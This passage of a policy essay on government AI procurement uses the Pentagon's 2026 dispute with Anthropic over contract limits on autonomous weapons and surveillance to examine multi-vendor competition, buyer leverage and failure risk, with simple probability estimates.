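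The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests these arguments because the government did refuse a leading supplier. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The account below comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

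| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| January 9, 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put such a term in every AI contract |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to agree |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses to drop the two limits |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with it |
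| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply chain risk |
| March 26 | A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks these measures |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| August 27 | The San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
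| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking veto power over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the military would be relying on a "black box" that a hostile company could manipulate. He also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it would have to call for permission, in real time, to get an exception to the limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

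Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. It said that once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see the military's requests or alter the model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court in May, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, and Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

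### Two courts, two answers

Rita Lin, the San Francisco judge, found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to make contractors end all business with the company, but she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

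The majority in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the designation before it, which rested on a 2018 supply chain security law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's political views. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had described the two disputed limits as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic's training makes Claude refuse some requests whatever the contract says.

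Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit, which had not yet ruled on the rehearing request, would probably take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can buy it at GSA's discounted prices. The administration has not been united. A week after Lin's ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon still stood by its ban.

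### Rival suppliers strengthened the buyer

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he "had many other vendors to choose from", and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to them. This supports the argument for several suppliers, though the move took months because Claude had been the only AI model on the classified networks. At the February meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. FedRAMP deferred to Microsoft, but a government that depends on a company may instead try to force it to cooperate.

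The Pentagon used its bargaining power to remove a supplier's safety limits, whereas most arguments for a strong buyer assume that the buyer is the more careful party. Suppose each vendor independently has a 50 percent chance of accepting a term that drops such limits. The buyer's chance of finding at least one willing vendor is then 50 percent with one vendor, 87.5 percent with three and 99.6 percent with eight. Having more vendors also helps an agency that wants stricter testing than most of them offer, so competition makes it easier for the buyer to get what it wants, whether or not that is safer.

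Hegseth's supporters can reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government may do within the law. If that company were a monopolist, its limits would be hard to challenge even if they were mistaken. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the developer knows best where its model fails, and that existing law may permit uses the model cannot handle safely. If Congress set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, those limits would bind the military whichever vendor it chose, and no company could win a contract by offering to drop them.

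### What the other vendors learned

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the administration cut off Anthropic, and eight companies joined the classified program in May. These companies may have been willing to accept the Pentagon's terms all along, so their agreements do not prove that Anthropic's punishment frightened them. Hegseth had said that the other vendors never raised concerns like Anthropic's.

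More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the FDA. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group for computer and communications companies, argues that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. Anthropic goes further in its petition, claiming that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

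These are interested parties, but the incentive they describe is plausible. In January, Amodei sent the Pentagon a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits, based on the model's capabilities, edge cases and failures. A vendor that saw what followed may disclose fewer failures. That would undermine documentation rules elsewhere. The budget office's memo requires civilian suppliers to provide an acceptable use policy, the kind of document the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing. An agency that wants candid safety documents needs to be able to turn down a supplier without punishing it for its candor.

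### What a second and third supplier add

Being able to compare suppliers helps an overseer even if it never switches between them. FedRAMP's reviewers had seen encryption details from Amazon and Google, so they could tell Microsoft that its competitors supplied them. With only one cloud company, the reviewers would have had little basis for judging whether their request was reasonable. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft built its cloud partly on decades-old software, but knowing about that difference is useful to a buyer. An agency with access to several AI models can likewise test them side by side to see which one makes errors that the others avoid.

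Using several suppliers also reduces the chance that one failure stops every agency at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and the Social Security Administration closed its offices for the day. Suppose each AI supplier has a 10 percent chance a year of a serious flaw. The chance that all agencies are affected in the same year is 10 percent if they share one supplier, but 0.1 percent if they divide their work among three independent suppliers.

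The average damage does not fall, though. The chance that at least one of the three has a serious flaw rises to about 27 percent, and each flaw then affects a third of the work. Spreading the work is better only if a failure in all of it does more than three times the harm of a failure in one third of it. That is likely for benefit payments or military communications, where one agency or system can cover for another.

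The suppliers must also be independent of one another. If half of each supplier's 10 percent risk of failure comes from a cloud that all three share, the chance that all three fail at once is about 5 percent, fifty times higher than with separate clouds. Three chatbots built on the same developer's model offer even less protection against a flaw in that model.

A fallback also has to work when an agency needs it. An agency could keep a second model running on a tenth of its requests. It would have to pay for integration and testing every year, but it would learn what a full switch requires. If that preparation cut the cost of replacing the main supplier from $200 million to $20 million, the agency in the earlier example would have reason to refuse a flawed product once the chance of a breach passed 4 percent, rather than 40 percent.
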